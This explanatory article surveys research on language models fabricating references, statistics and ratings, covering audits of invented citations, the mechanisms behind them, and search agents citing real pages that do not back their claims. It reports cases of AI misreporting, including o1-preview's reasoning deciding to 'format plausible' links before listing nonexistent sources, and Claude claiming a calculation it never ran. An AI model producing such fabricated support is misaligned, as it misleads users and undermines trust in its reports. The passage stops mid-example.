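# Fabricated numbers and citations as support for AI models' judgments

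## What counts as fabricated support

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that write text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. People ask them which treatment works better, whether a contract clause will hold up, or which laptop to buy. The chatbots often support their answers with a journal article, a percentage, a score out of ten, or a quotation. Sometimes the article does not exist, or nobody ever measured the percentage.

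A *judgment* is the evaluative or factual conclusion that a model gives, such as "this treatment works better". *Support* is whatever the model offers as a reason to believe the judgment. *Fabrication* means producing support that has no source. Researchers usually class it as *hallucination*, a broader term for plausible but false model output that also covers plain errors such as a wrong birthday. A lot of fabricated support has reached published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

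A model's judgment and the support it gives can fail separately. The model may recommend a good drug by citing a trial that never took place, or draw the wrong conclusion from a real trial. Whether a false item counts as fabricated support depends on how the model uses it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular models, asked in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different wrong titles, each with a wrong year. The title was the answer in that case, so the judgment itself was false. Had a model cited one of those dissertations as evidence for a claim about machine learning, the title would have been fabricated support.

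### Why false support differs from a false statement

American advertising law treats claims about evidence as claims in their own right. Under a 1984 policy statement from the FTC, the US agency that polices advertising, an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about a product. If the ad also uses a phrase such as "tests prove" or "studies show", the advertiser must have at least the advertised level of evidence. Later FTC staff guidance for sellers of health products gives the example of an ad claiming that millions of dollars of government research proved a product effective, when that research had examined only the safety of its active ingredient. The ad is deceptive even if the advertiser has other, good research showing that the product works.

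The same reasoning applies to a model's answer. If the model makes a false statement without support, the reader has only the model's word for it. False support gives the reader a reason to believe the statement, which may persuade someone who was inclined to doubt it.

It also relies on the authority of someone else, such as a journal, a testing laboratory or a crowd of satisfied customers. Another example in the FTC guidance is an ad claiming that 90% of cardiologists regularly take a vitamin supplement. Taken literally, the figure describes only what cardiologists do, but consumers will probably take it to mean that the supplement is good for the heart.

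Finally, support points to something outside the text, so in principle somebody can check it. "This kettle is excellent" gives a reader nothing to look up, but "94% of owners are satisfied" implies a survey, with a question, a date and a number of respondents. Zhao and colleagues chose to audit references for this reason: "A cited reference exists or it does not." Other kinds of support are rarely so clear-cut.

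### The kinds of false support

The examples here are made up, and all of them concern an imaginary sleep supplement.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The cited work does not exist | A 2021 trial of the supplement, complete with authors and page numbers, that nobody ran or published |
| Corrupted reference | The work exists, but some of its details are wrong | A real 2019 trial, dated 2016 and credited to the wrong first author |
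| Unsupported citation | The work exists but does not back the claim | A real trial of the supplement for leg cramps, cited as proof that it improves sleep |
| Invented statistic | Nobody measured the figure | "73% of users fall asleep faster", with no survey or trial behind it |
| Misattributed number | The figure is real but belongs to something else | A 12-minute gain in sleep that the trial recorded in its placebo group |
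| Invented score or ranking | Nobody rated or ranked anything | "8.7 out of 10 for effectiveness", on a scale that no one has applied |
| False precision | The figure is more exact than the measurement allows | "31.46% less time awake", from 20 people guessing to the nearest half hour |

Only some of these are fabrication in the strict sense. Corrupted references, unsupported citations and misattributed numbers start from something real, and false precision adds invented digits to a real measurement. A quotation may be attributed to a source that doesn't exist, or to a real source that doesn't contain the words.

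Researchers define fabricated citations differently. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential fields: title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. This includes a citation that gives the wrong authors for a real paper, but not one with only a formatting error. Zhao and colleagues counted only references whose titles had no match, so they would not have counted the citation with the wrong authors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates invented references from real ones with incorrect details. This seems better, because a reader can usually still find the work when only some details are wrong.

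These choices greatly affect the counts. The researcher Ansari hand-coded 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. According to a summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) instead scored each citation it could not verify by its resemblance to the nearest real publication. Only 6.0% resembled nothing in the index, and 31% were corrupted versions of real titles. Another 58.3% were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for a match. The samples differ, since human authors and reviewers had already missed the fabrications in Ansari's, but the last figure suggests that a headline hallucination rate can consist mostly of citations to real papers.

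A number can be real and still not support the claim it appears in. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents, which are models that run experiments and write up the results by themselves. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57. The agent's files did contain a 1.57, but it was a running time in seconds. They estimate that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values used in the wrong place, and that a simple search for the number would not have caught most of them.

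Much less work exists on support that is accurate but used misleadingly. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading model output. All 50 test for made-up content, but only three touch on statements that are technically true and still mislead. The paper includes real citations used out of context in this second category.

### A worked example

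Suppose a user asks a model to suggest a kettle, and the model gives the following answer. The product, figures and journal are made up for illustration.

> The Brenholt K2 is the best electric kettle for most households. It scores 9.2 out of 10, 94% of owners are satisfied with it, and it ranks second of 40 kettles for energy efficiency. A 2023 study in the *Journal of Domestic Boiling* found that it heats water 18% faster than its rivals.

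The first sentence is the judgment and the rest is support. If the answer has no basis, the score (9.2), the 94% statistic, the second-place ranking, and the study with its 18% statistic are all invented. But a reader cannot tell that from the wording, and each piece could instead be wrong in a milder way.

To verify the score, a reader needs to know who gave it, on what scale, and on which page. The 9.2 would be misattributed if a magazine had given it to the older K1, and falsely precise if a reviewer had given "nine or so".

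The satisfaction figure needs to come from a survey, with details of who ran it, how many owners answered, and what they were asked. If 16 of 17 owners said they were satisfied, 94% is arithmetically correct but suggests far more evidence than there is. If the question was about delivery, the number is real but misattributed.

The ranking can be checked against a published list of 40 kettles, with a date and a stated measure of efficiency. Searching for the study's title and journal shows whether it exists and whether the details are right. Someone then has to read the study, because a real study of kettles that never tested the K2 would be an unsupported citation, and a database lookup would not reveal that.

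Failing to find a score in a search is weaker evidence of fabrication than it looks, since the score may be behind a paywall or on a page that has since disappeared. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had the same difficulty with their research agents. They labelled the numbers they couldn't find "not found" and refused to treat them as fabricated on that basis, because an agent may have computed a value and never saved it.

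Support can be weak without being fabricated. The FTC guidance describes an ad that accurately reports a survey in which more than 75% of customers noticed better memory after taking a supplement. The survey cannot show that the supplement helps memory, because a placebo might have produced the same reports.

### How a model produces text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Many continuations of "a 2023 study in the Journal of" are plausible, but most don't complete a real reference, and no step in this process checks whether the study exists.

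The probabilities come from *pre-training*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of information and what almost every kind of document looks like, including reference lists.

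Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise because training fits the model to the overall distribution of language, and that they would arise even if every training document were correct. They think it is a mistake to blame fabrication on word-by-word generation, since people also produce one word at a time. Writing one word at a time also does not rule out planning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers found that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model had chosen a rhyming word before it began the line of verse that ended with it.

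*Post-training* is everything developers do to the base model after pretraining. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can come from automatic checks, as with mathematics and code, or from human preferences. When they come from human preferences, developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict how people would rate an answer.

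This stage can teach a model to decline. Anthropic found circuitry in Claude that makes it decline to answer by default, and other circuitry that turns off this default when a question concerns something familiar. If a person's name is familiar but nothing else about them is, that circuitry may wrongly turn off the default, and the model makes something up. Scoring can also discourage caution. Kalai and colleagues note that most tests of models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Still, AAP's announcement of the safety report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common.

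*Retrieval* means giving the model documents from a web search or a database to use while it answers. The retrieved text becomes part of the input and affects the probabilities of the next tokens, so the model can copy a real title or link from it. But the model still writes the answer token by token, and it can miscopy a detail, attach a real page to the wrong claim, or add a link that wasn't in the results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that models given real search results still fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they gave.

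### Fabrication and lying

"Fabrication" here means support without a source, whatever the intent. Lying is a narrower idea. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, in which a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith has not lied. A made-up citation therefore shows that a statement is false, but not that whoever made the statement believed it was false or intended anyone to believe it.

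Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and complete a familiar pattern. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The output is the same in all three cases. They place the typical fabricated citation among the least strategic cases, as a side effect of training that rewarded fluent text that looks like a citation. To call an output strategic, they want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents the false belief as advancing that objective, and selects the output for that reason.

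*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) supplies intent through the model's instructions. It defines the probability of hallucination as one minus the probability of a correct answer to an ordinary question. The probability of lying is the same quantity when the instructions give the model a reason to mislead, for example by casting it as a salesperson who must sell a product no matter what. This makes lying measurable but leaves out any intent a model might have without instructions.

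The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "bullshitting" for giving an answer without caring whether it is true, which falls between honest error and lying. Anthropic applies the term to cases in which Claude, asked for a cosine that was hard to compute, claimed to have run a calculation, but researchers could find no trace of it inside the model. Much fabricated support looks more like bullshitting than lying.

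Some cases come closer to lying. For the safety report on its o1-preview model, OpenAI (2024) used another model to read the written reasoning behind about 100,000 answers. This second model flagged 0.38% of the answers as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the reasoning contained some sign that the answer was wrong. These occurred mainly when a prompt asked for references and o1-preview had no internet access to check them. In one case, a user asked for more sources on brownies. The reasoning included a note that the model could not retrieve real web addresses and should "format plausible ones", and the answer listed a dozen references that did not exist.

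Something like the belief condition is met here if the model's written reasoning is a fair guide to what produced the answer, but OpenAI calls that an open question. Intention is harder to establish. OpenAI found no case in which the model set out to deceive for any purpose beyond satisfying the request, and a model that treated the request as a matter of format would produce roughly the same list of plausible links.

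## How models produce references that do not exist

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently and how often they bought and how much they spent. The answer included a reference with four authors, a year, a title, a journal, and volume and page numbers. No such paper exists, but several parts of the reference are real.

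### One field at a time

The model wrote the authors' names first. Chitturi and Raghunathan appear together on a real paper, so once the model had written the first name, the other was likely to follow. The model then added two more names and the year 2010, which is believable for the subject, though not recent. The title opens with "RFM and CLV" (CLV stands for customer lifetime value), as a real paper's title does, but the rest is invented. The journal, the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, is real and suits the topic. The volume and page numbers, 12(1) and 1–10, are invented but would look normal in almost any journal.

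Every field is a reasonable guess given the fields before it. The probability of the whole reference is the product of these guesses:

P(reference) = P(authors) × P(year | authors) × P(title | authors, year) × P(journal | all of these) × P(numbers | all of these)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model has learned a famous reference so well that each of the five factors is 0.95. It will then write exactly that reference about 77% of the time. For an obscure topic, the model may have learned only what references in the field tend to look like, and the best candidate for each part of the reference might have a probability of 0.3. The model would then write the most likely combination about 0.2% of the time. Otherwise it writes another combination of plausible parts, and very few of those match a published work.

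If this is right, repeating a request should produce the same real references but different invented ones. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the same requests to 13 models and scored the stability of the titles, from 0 if every title was different to near 1 if the same titles kept coming back. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones. Real references scored higher in all 13 models.

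Models get some parts of a reference wrong much more often than others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine fairly small open-weight models write 108,000 computer science references from memory. They checked each part against OpenAlex, a public index of research. When asked for 15 references at a time, every model got the authors right in fewer than 14% of them. The most accurate model got about 40% of titles right, but only 8% of references entirely right. The citation style, such as APA or MLA, made no measurable difference.

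Oddly, that same model gave a correct DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for 53.5% of its references, more often than it gave a correct title. The automatic check began by looking up the DOI, so it may have accepted working DOIs that belonged to other papers.

### Why well-known works come out right

Niimi tested whether GPT-4.1 gives more accurate references for papers that are cited more often. He asked for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 referred to a real paper but had details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. For the real papers, he compared the citation count with how closely the model's reference matched the true record. The match improved steadily with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), so going from 10 citations to 100 helped about as much as going from 100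 to 1,000.

Niimi could not observe how often each reference appears in the training data, so citation counts serve as a proxy. A heavily cited paper appears in thousands of reference lists, as well as in lecture notes and blog posts. Training on each copy of the reference makes the model more likely to reproduce the reference.

Niimi also identifies two thresholds. When a paper has around 90 citations, the model starts to shift from assembling plausible references to recalling particular ones. At around 1,248, it reproduces them almost word for word. The lower figure comes from a curve fitted to about 80 references. The upper one is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a group whose references were nearly perfect, so it could easily have been different with another sample.

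The model also got some references wrong for papers with more than 1,248 citations. It gave the wrong year, journal and page numbers for a well-known paper on retrieval with 12,218 citations. In another case, it took the author list from Ian Goodfellow's work on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, and attached a title that sounds like a survey article. Niimi thinks the model blended two famous papers by Goodfellow and his co-authors, which have almost the same name, with other people's surveys of the subject.

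The parts of a reference also differ in how much repetition they need before a model gets them right. Titles and first authors became more accurate early as citation counts rose. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to the count. Niimi's explanation is that people usually mention a paper by its title and first author, and give the remaining details only in reference lists. The model seems to pick a year when the topic was popular.

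This pattern also helps explain why models often invent references when asked for new research. Xu and colleagues sorted their models' references by the publication year the models gave. About 28% of those dated 2000 were invented, compared with almost 99% of those dated 2025. New papers have had little time to accumulate mentions, and some appeared after the models' training data ended. Familiarity also matters within a single discipline. Linardon and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less well-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

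### Facts seen only once

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect models to make errors on rare facts. Their main example is birthdays. No rule connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess or decline to answer.

The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If someone draws statements at random from a huge pool, and a fifth of those drawn so far concern facts that have come up only once, then roughly a fifth of future draws will concern facts that have not come up yet. Pre-training pushes a model to match the overall distribution of its training text, so the model should give about a fifth of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. Nothing in that text distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

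In the version that allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer, the bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- N is the number of training statements.
- s is the *singleton rate*, the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by N.
- E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ).
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the share of the model's own output that it rates as likely with the share of real text that it rates as likely.

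If 20 million of 100 million statements about birthdays give a birthday that appears nowhere else, s is 0.20. With 364 possible wrong dates, 2/E is about 0.005, and the term containing N is about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero and the error rate should be at least 18%. This bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, but it is useful only with a lot of data. With 10,000 statements, the term containing N is 0.90, so the bound is negative and doesn't rule out any error rate.

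A badly calibrated model can escape the bound. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately concentrating a model's probability on well-learned facts reduced hallucination. A model can also escape the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know". They therefore think hallucination is unavoidable only for well-calibrated base models.

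It is less clear that this argument explains invented references. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala point out that most references appear more than once. Even a paper that nobody cites is usually listed on its authors' CVs, on university websites and in several indexes. They conclude that statistics alone do not force a model to invent titles, and suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model has to store much besides bibliographies.

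Niimi's results support them. A paper with 50 citations has almost certainly appeared many times in the training data, and GPT-4.1 still tended to get the details of such papers wrong. The once-seen argument may better explain errors in small details, such as the page numbers of an obscure article. Errors in whole references seem more likely to come from imperfect storage of facts the model has seen repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues also allow for this, under the heading of "poor models".

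The theory has another limit. *Innovation* (2026) observes that the bound in the earlier paper becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements. This probably matters little for references, because the number of plausible unused titles is enormous.

### Recognising a familiar name

A model could avoid inventing references if it had an internal signal that it did not know a work. Anthropic's finding that familiar names switch off Claude's default of declining to answer suggests that such signals exist, at least for people's names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in small models from Google and Meta. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if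 it got every fact wrong.

They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, Google's Gemma 2 2B model refused to answer nearly every question, including one about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The effects were weaker in larger models.

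Ferrando and colleagues did not test references, which are a harder case because a made-up reference may combine familiar surnames and a familiar journal in a new way. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct whether a field of a reference, such as its title or authors, was wrong. When judging the kind of field it was trained on, a probe given one wrong field and one correct one picked out the wrong one 81% to 92% of the time. A probe trained on titles did little better than chance on authors, and the same was true of other pairs of fields. The probes therefore found information about which fields are wrong, but no general signal that a reference is false.

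Chen and colleagues also found small groups of neurons, between 30 and 224 for each reference field, that were more active when the field was wrong. Switching off the title group raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and making it four times as active cut the share to 4.7%. Each test used at most 100 references, so the improvement amounts to only about six more correct titles. The drop is too large to be chance, but the increased activity also affected every other field, and correct author lists fell to zero. This looks more like general damage to the model than a specific effect on titles.

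### Naser's audit of ten models

Researchers began counting fabricated references soon after ChatGPT was released. Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated, often with real authors attached to invented titles.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by the engineer M.Z. Naser, is a much larger audit that uses automatic checks. It covers ten models and 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language-related AI. Naser asked each model for at least eight papers on a topic and told it to cite only papers it was confident existed. He asked either for the most important and influential papers, which he calls "seminal", or for recent advances from 2020 to 2025.

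A program looked up each reference in three scholarly databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the best match out of 100. It gave up to 60 points for the title, based on the share of words in common, and up to 20 each for the authors and the year. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. He also reported results for a looser threshold of 65.

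| Model | References | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
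| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

At the stricter threshold, the rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. OpenAI's small model improved greatly from one generation to the next, but Anthropic's got somewhat worse. The larger model did better in both families where Naser could compare sizes, Llama 4 and GPT-5.

The rate also varied by subject. It was 26.6% for language-related AI, where much of the work is free online, and 50.1% for structural engineering, where most work appears in subscription journals. All ten models did worse when asked for recent papers than for seminal ones. The overall rate was 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for seminal ones.

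Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics and told them not to cite papers or authors. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. He concludes that requests for references cause the fabrication, but the experiment shows only that the models followed the instruction. A better test would have asked for explanations without mentioning citations.

### What the audit's rates measure

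The scoring can count a nearly correct reference as hallucinated and one with invented authors as real. If a real paper has ten different words in its title and a model gives the right authors and year but leaves out four of those words, the reference scores 76 and counts as hallucinated. If the model gives the exact title and year but entirely wrong authors, the reference scores 80 and counts as real.

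Naser checked the program's verdicts by having another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 225 of the references. The search found 8 of the 75 in the lowest group (10.7%). Counting these real papers as fabricated makes the paper's rates too high, although the paper describes them as conservative for this reason. A bigger problem is that the headline rates count every reference that scored between 65 and 79 as hallucinated, even though the search confirmed 71 of the 75 sampled from that group. Across all ten models, the stricter threshold leaves 41.7% of references unmatched and the looser one leaves 17.4%. Correcting both groups for the errors found in the samples gives about 17%.

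The rates for the two kinds of request raise a different problem. If 74.1% of references to recent papers and 55.0% of references to seminal ones were unmatched, the overall rate should lie between those figures, but it is 41.7%.

A third kind of request probably accounts for the difference. Naser also gave the models lists of candidate papers and told them to pick the five most relevant. A model that copies from a list has little chance to invent anything. If every pick from the lists matched, references from memory would need to make up about 65% of the total to produce the overall rate. Judging by the number of responses, Naser used about as many list requests as memory requests. The instructions would then lead to eight references from memory for every five from a list, a similar share of 62%.

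If this explanation is correct, the list requests pull the overall rates down, and the corrected figure of about 17% understates how often models give nonexistent references when someone asks for references from memory. Assigning all of the lowest-scoring references to the memory requests suggests that roughly a quarter of the references produced by those requests did not exist. This estimate is rough, but it is probably closer to what a user would experience than either 42% or 17%.

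The ranking of the models may also be distorted, because the good scores of the two GPT-5 models may partly reflect copying. These two models gave far fewer references than the others. Picking five references from every list would give about 3,030 per model, which is most of what each GPT-5 model produced.

The audit also provides little evidence about the strongest systems. Naser left out the largest models and those trained to reason at length before answering, and none of the ten models tested could search the web.

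### Agreement, repetition and wording as filters

Because invented references vary so much, Naser suggests two ways to filter them without a database. The first is to ask several models and keep the references they agree on. Of the titles given by a single model, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more.

The second method is to ask one model the same question three times. Titles that appeared once matched 28.6% of the time, and those that appeared at least twice matched 88.9%.

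The stability scores in *GhostCite* support the idea behind both filters, but the exact figures may be too favourable. If they include the list requests, some of the agreement arose only because several models were choosing from the same list. The filters also favour famous papers. A correct reference to an obscure study is likely to appear only once, so someone searching for overlooked work would discard much of what they wanted.

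Naser also trained a classifier to recognise fabricated references from their wording alone, using 27 features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. References labelled "hallucinated" had fewer authors on average than the others (1.81 against 2.07), and 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the others. Given one reference from each group, the classifier identified the one labelled "hallucinated" 88% of the time, or 83% on average for models left out of its training data. For Kimi K2.5, the figure was only 67%. Many of the references labelled "hallucinated" were probably real, so the classifier may partly have learned to detect incomplete references.

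### Higher rates in GhostCite

Xu and colleagues found much higher rates. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 331,809, of which 50.3% matched no known title. The rates ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The rate was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures are better supported than Naser's in one respect. Xu and colleagues counted a reference as invalid only if its title differed noticeably from every title they could find, so a real paper with the wrong authors or year counted as valid. When people checked 400 of the invalid references, they agreed with 98% of the verdicts.

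However, the instructions were unusually demanding. Each model had to supply exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and nothing else, so it could not give a shorter list or indicate that it had run out. This may be one reason the full GPT-5 did so much worse here than its smaller versions in Naser's audit. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline and warn against treating them as estimates of the rates in everyday use.

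The share of invented references also varies widely by topic. DeepSeek invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models overall, invented 97.2% in digital libraries. In artificial intelligence, none of the references from xAI's Grok 4 were valid. It had mostly assembled them from example papers in the prompt.

Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning did not help consistently. The average rate rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is weak evidence about search alone, because Xu and colleagues changed both settings at once and accessed the models through an outside service that may not have offered their full search tools.

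### Corrupted references when search is on

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, is a better test of search. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 real papers (only the first author for papers with three or more) and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a text format that researchers use to store references. Each model used its own developer's search tools. These models are newer and stronger than most of those in the other studies, though none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

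The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. Most of the errors were omissions, with 10.1% of all fields missing. Another 3.5% were partly right, 1.0% came from a different paper or version, and 1.8% were made up. The user had supplied a real title, so the 1.8% figure doesn't show that these models rarely invent references.

Errors tended to occur together in the same entries. If they had been spread evenly, fewer than a quarter of the entries would have been entirely correct. Some entries had the wrong author, title and venue, which suggests that the model had described another paper. Others had a single wrong detail, such as a page range.

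Even with search, the models were less accurate on less familiar papers. Accuracy was 92.7% for popular papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Accuracy on page numbers fell the most, from 93.2% for popular papers to 41.4% for recent ones. Gemini's accuracy dropped about 10 points between popular and recent papers, while Claude's dropped almost 39, so the quality of the search tool or the way the model uses it seems to matter a lot.

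The author field scores higher in these results than in Chen and colleagues' study, partly because the main test checked only the first author's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to be correct, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. In about a third of the entries that failed the stricter test, the model had found the right paper but left out some of its authors.

Rao and Callison-Burch then tried taking the details from a database instead of having the model write them. Their tool, clibib, fetches the publisher's record for a paper, and the model uses that record to revise its first attempt. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that were already correct. When the model searched and used the tool in a single step, the improvement was smaller and 4.8% of correct fields became wrong.

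## Real sources that do not back the claim

When a chatbot can search the web, most of the sources it cites exist. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots took almost all the links they cited from their search results and wrote at most about 5% from memory. The links usually lead to real pages about the right subject, but those pages may not back the chatbot's claims.

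AI models often cite real sources that do not back their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. But the cited pages backed the claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

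### Where the support gets lost

The error can start with the search. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. Over 70% of all errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong page or nothing relevant. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

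Chatbots were 79% accurate in Hindi and 89% to 91% accurate in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English-language sources gave different details. These sources are real and on topic, but may not contain the fact in question.

Misreading a single page seems less common. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source *deep-research systems*, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Each system divides the work among agents, which are models with separate jobs. Searchers summarise what they find, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent on 20 research tasks and compared them with the material the agent had received. When MS-Agent's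 searcher summarised one page at a time, 0.9% of the sentences contained a mistake. The rate was 14.9% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

Models can seriously misread the real sources they cite. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of chatbots by public broadcasters, describes a ChatGPT answer about Ukraine's minerals deal with the US that attributed the phrase "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky. The article ChatGPT cited correctly attributed the words to his economy minister. Models can also mix in something they learned in training. In an example from *ReportBench* (2025), OpenAI's Deep Research credited a method to Kulkarni and cited a real paper that describes the method. Kulkarni did not write that paper but had published other work on the same subject.

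Agents make many more mistakes when they combine several pages. Suppose one page gives the boiling time of the imaginary Brenholt K2 kettle and another gives the average for its rivals, measured with a different amount of water. A model could combine them into "18% faster", a figure that appears on neither page. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher also wrote summaries covering all the results of a search, and 62.0% of the sampled sentences in them contained a mistake. The rate was 70.8% for the researcher's notes, perhaps partly because a small model wrote them.

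Later agents can then repeat a mistake unchanged. In one case that Hirsch and colleagues traced, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator passed it on with its citation.

AI systems can also put the right source beside the wrong sentence, or leave it out. About 70% of the errors that AI-Q's orchestrator introduced into final reports involved citations rather than content. It used uncited material, left citations out, or kept only some of those a sentence needed. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini credited a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper the *Telegraph* that contained none of the information. A system may also write a sentence first and look for a citation afterwards.

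Finally, the system may never have opened the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that five systems, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, mostly cited pages they had seen only in search results. It is hard to know how much they had read, because search results can include some of a page's text and Anthropic encrypts the results. Even a system that opens a page may not see all of it. QUEST often visited its sources but saw only extracts filtered to match what it was looking for.

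### Citation precision and recall

Researchers use two measures to score the citations in an answer:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that need a citation

Suppose an answer has ten citations and eight sentences, all of which need support.

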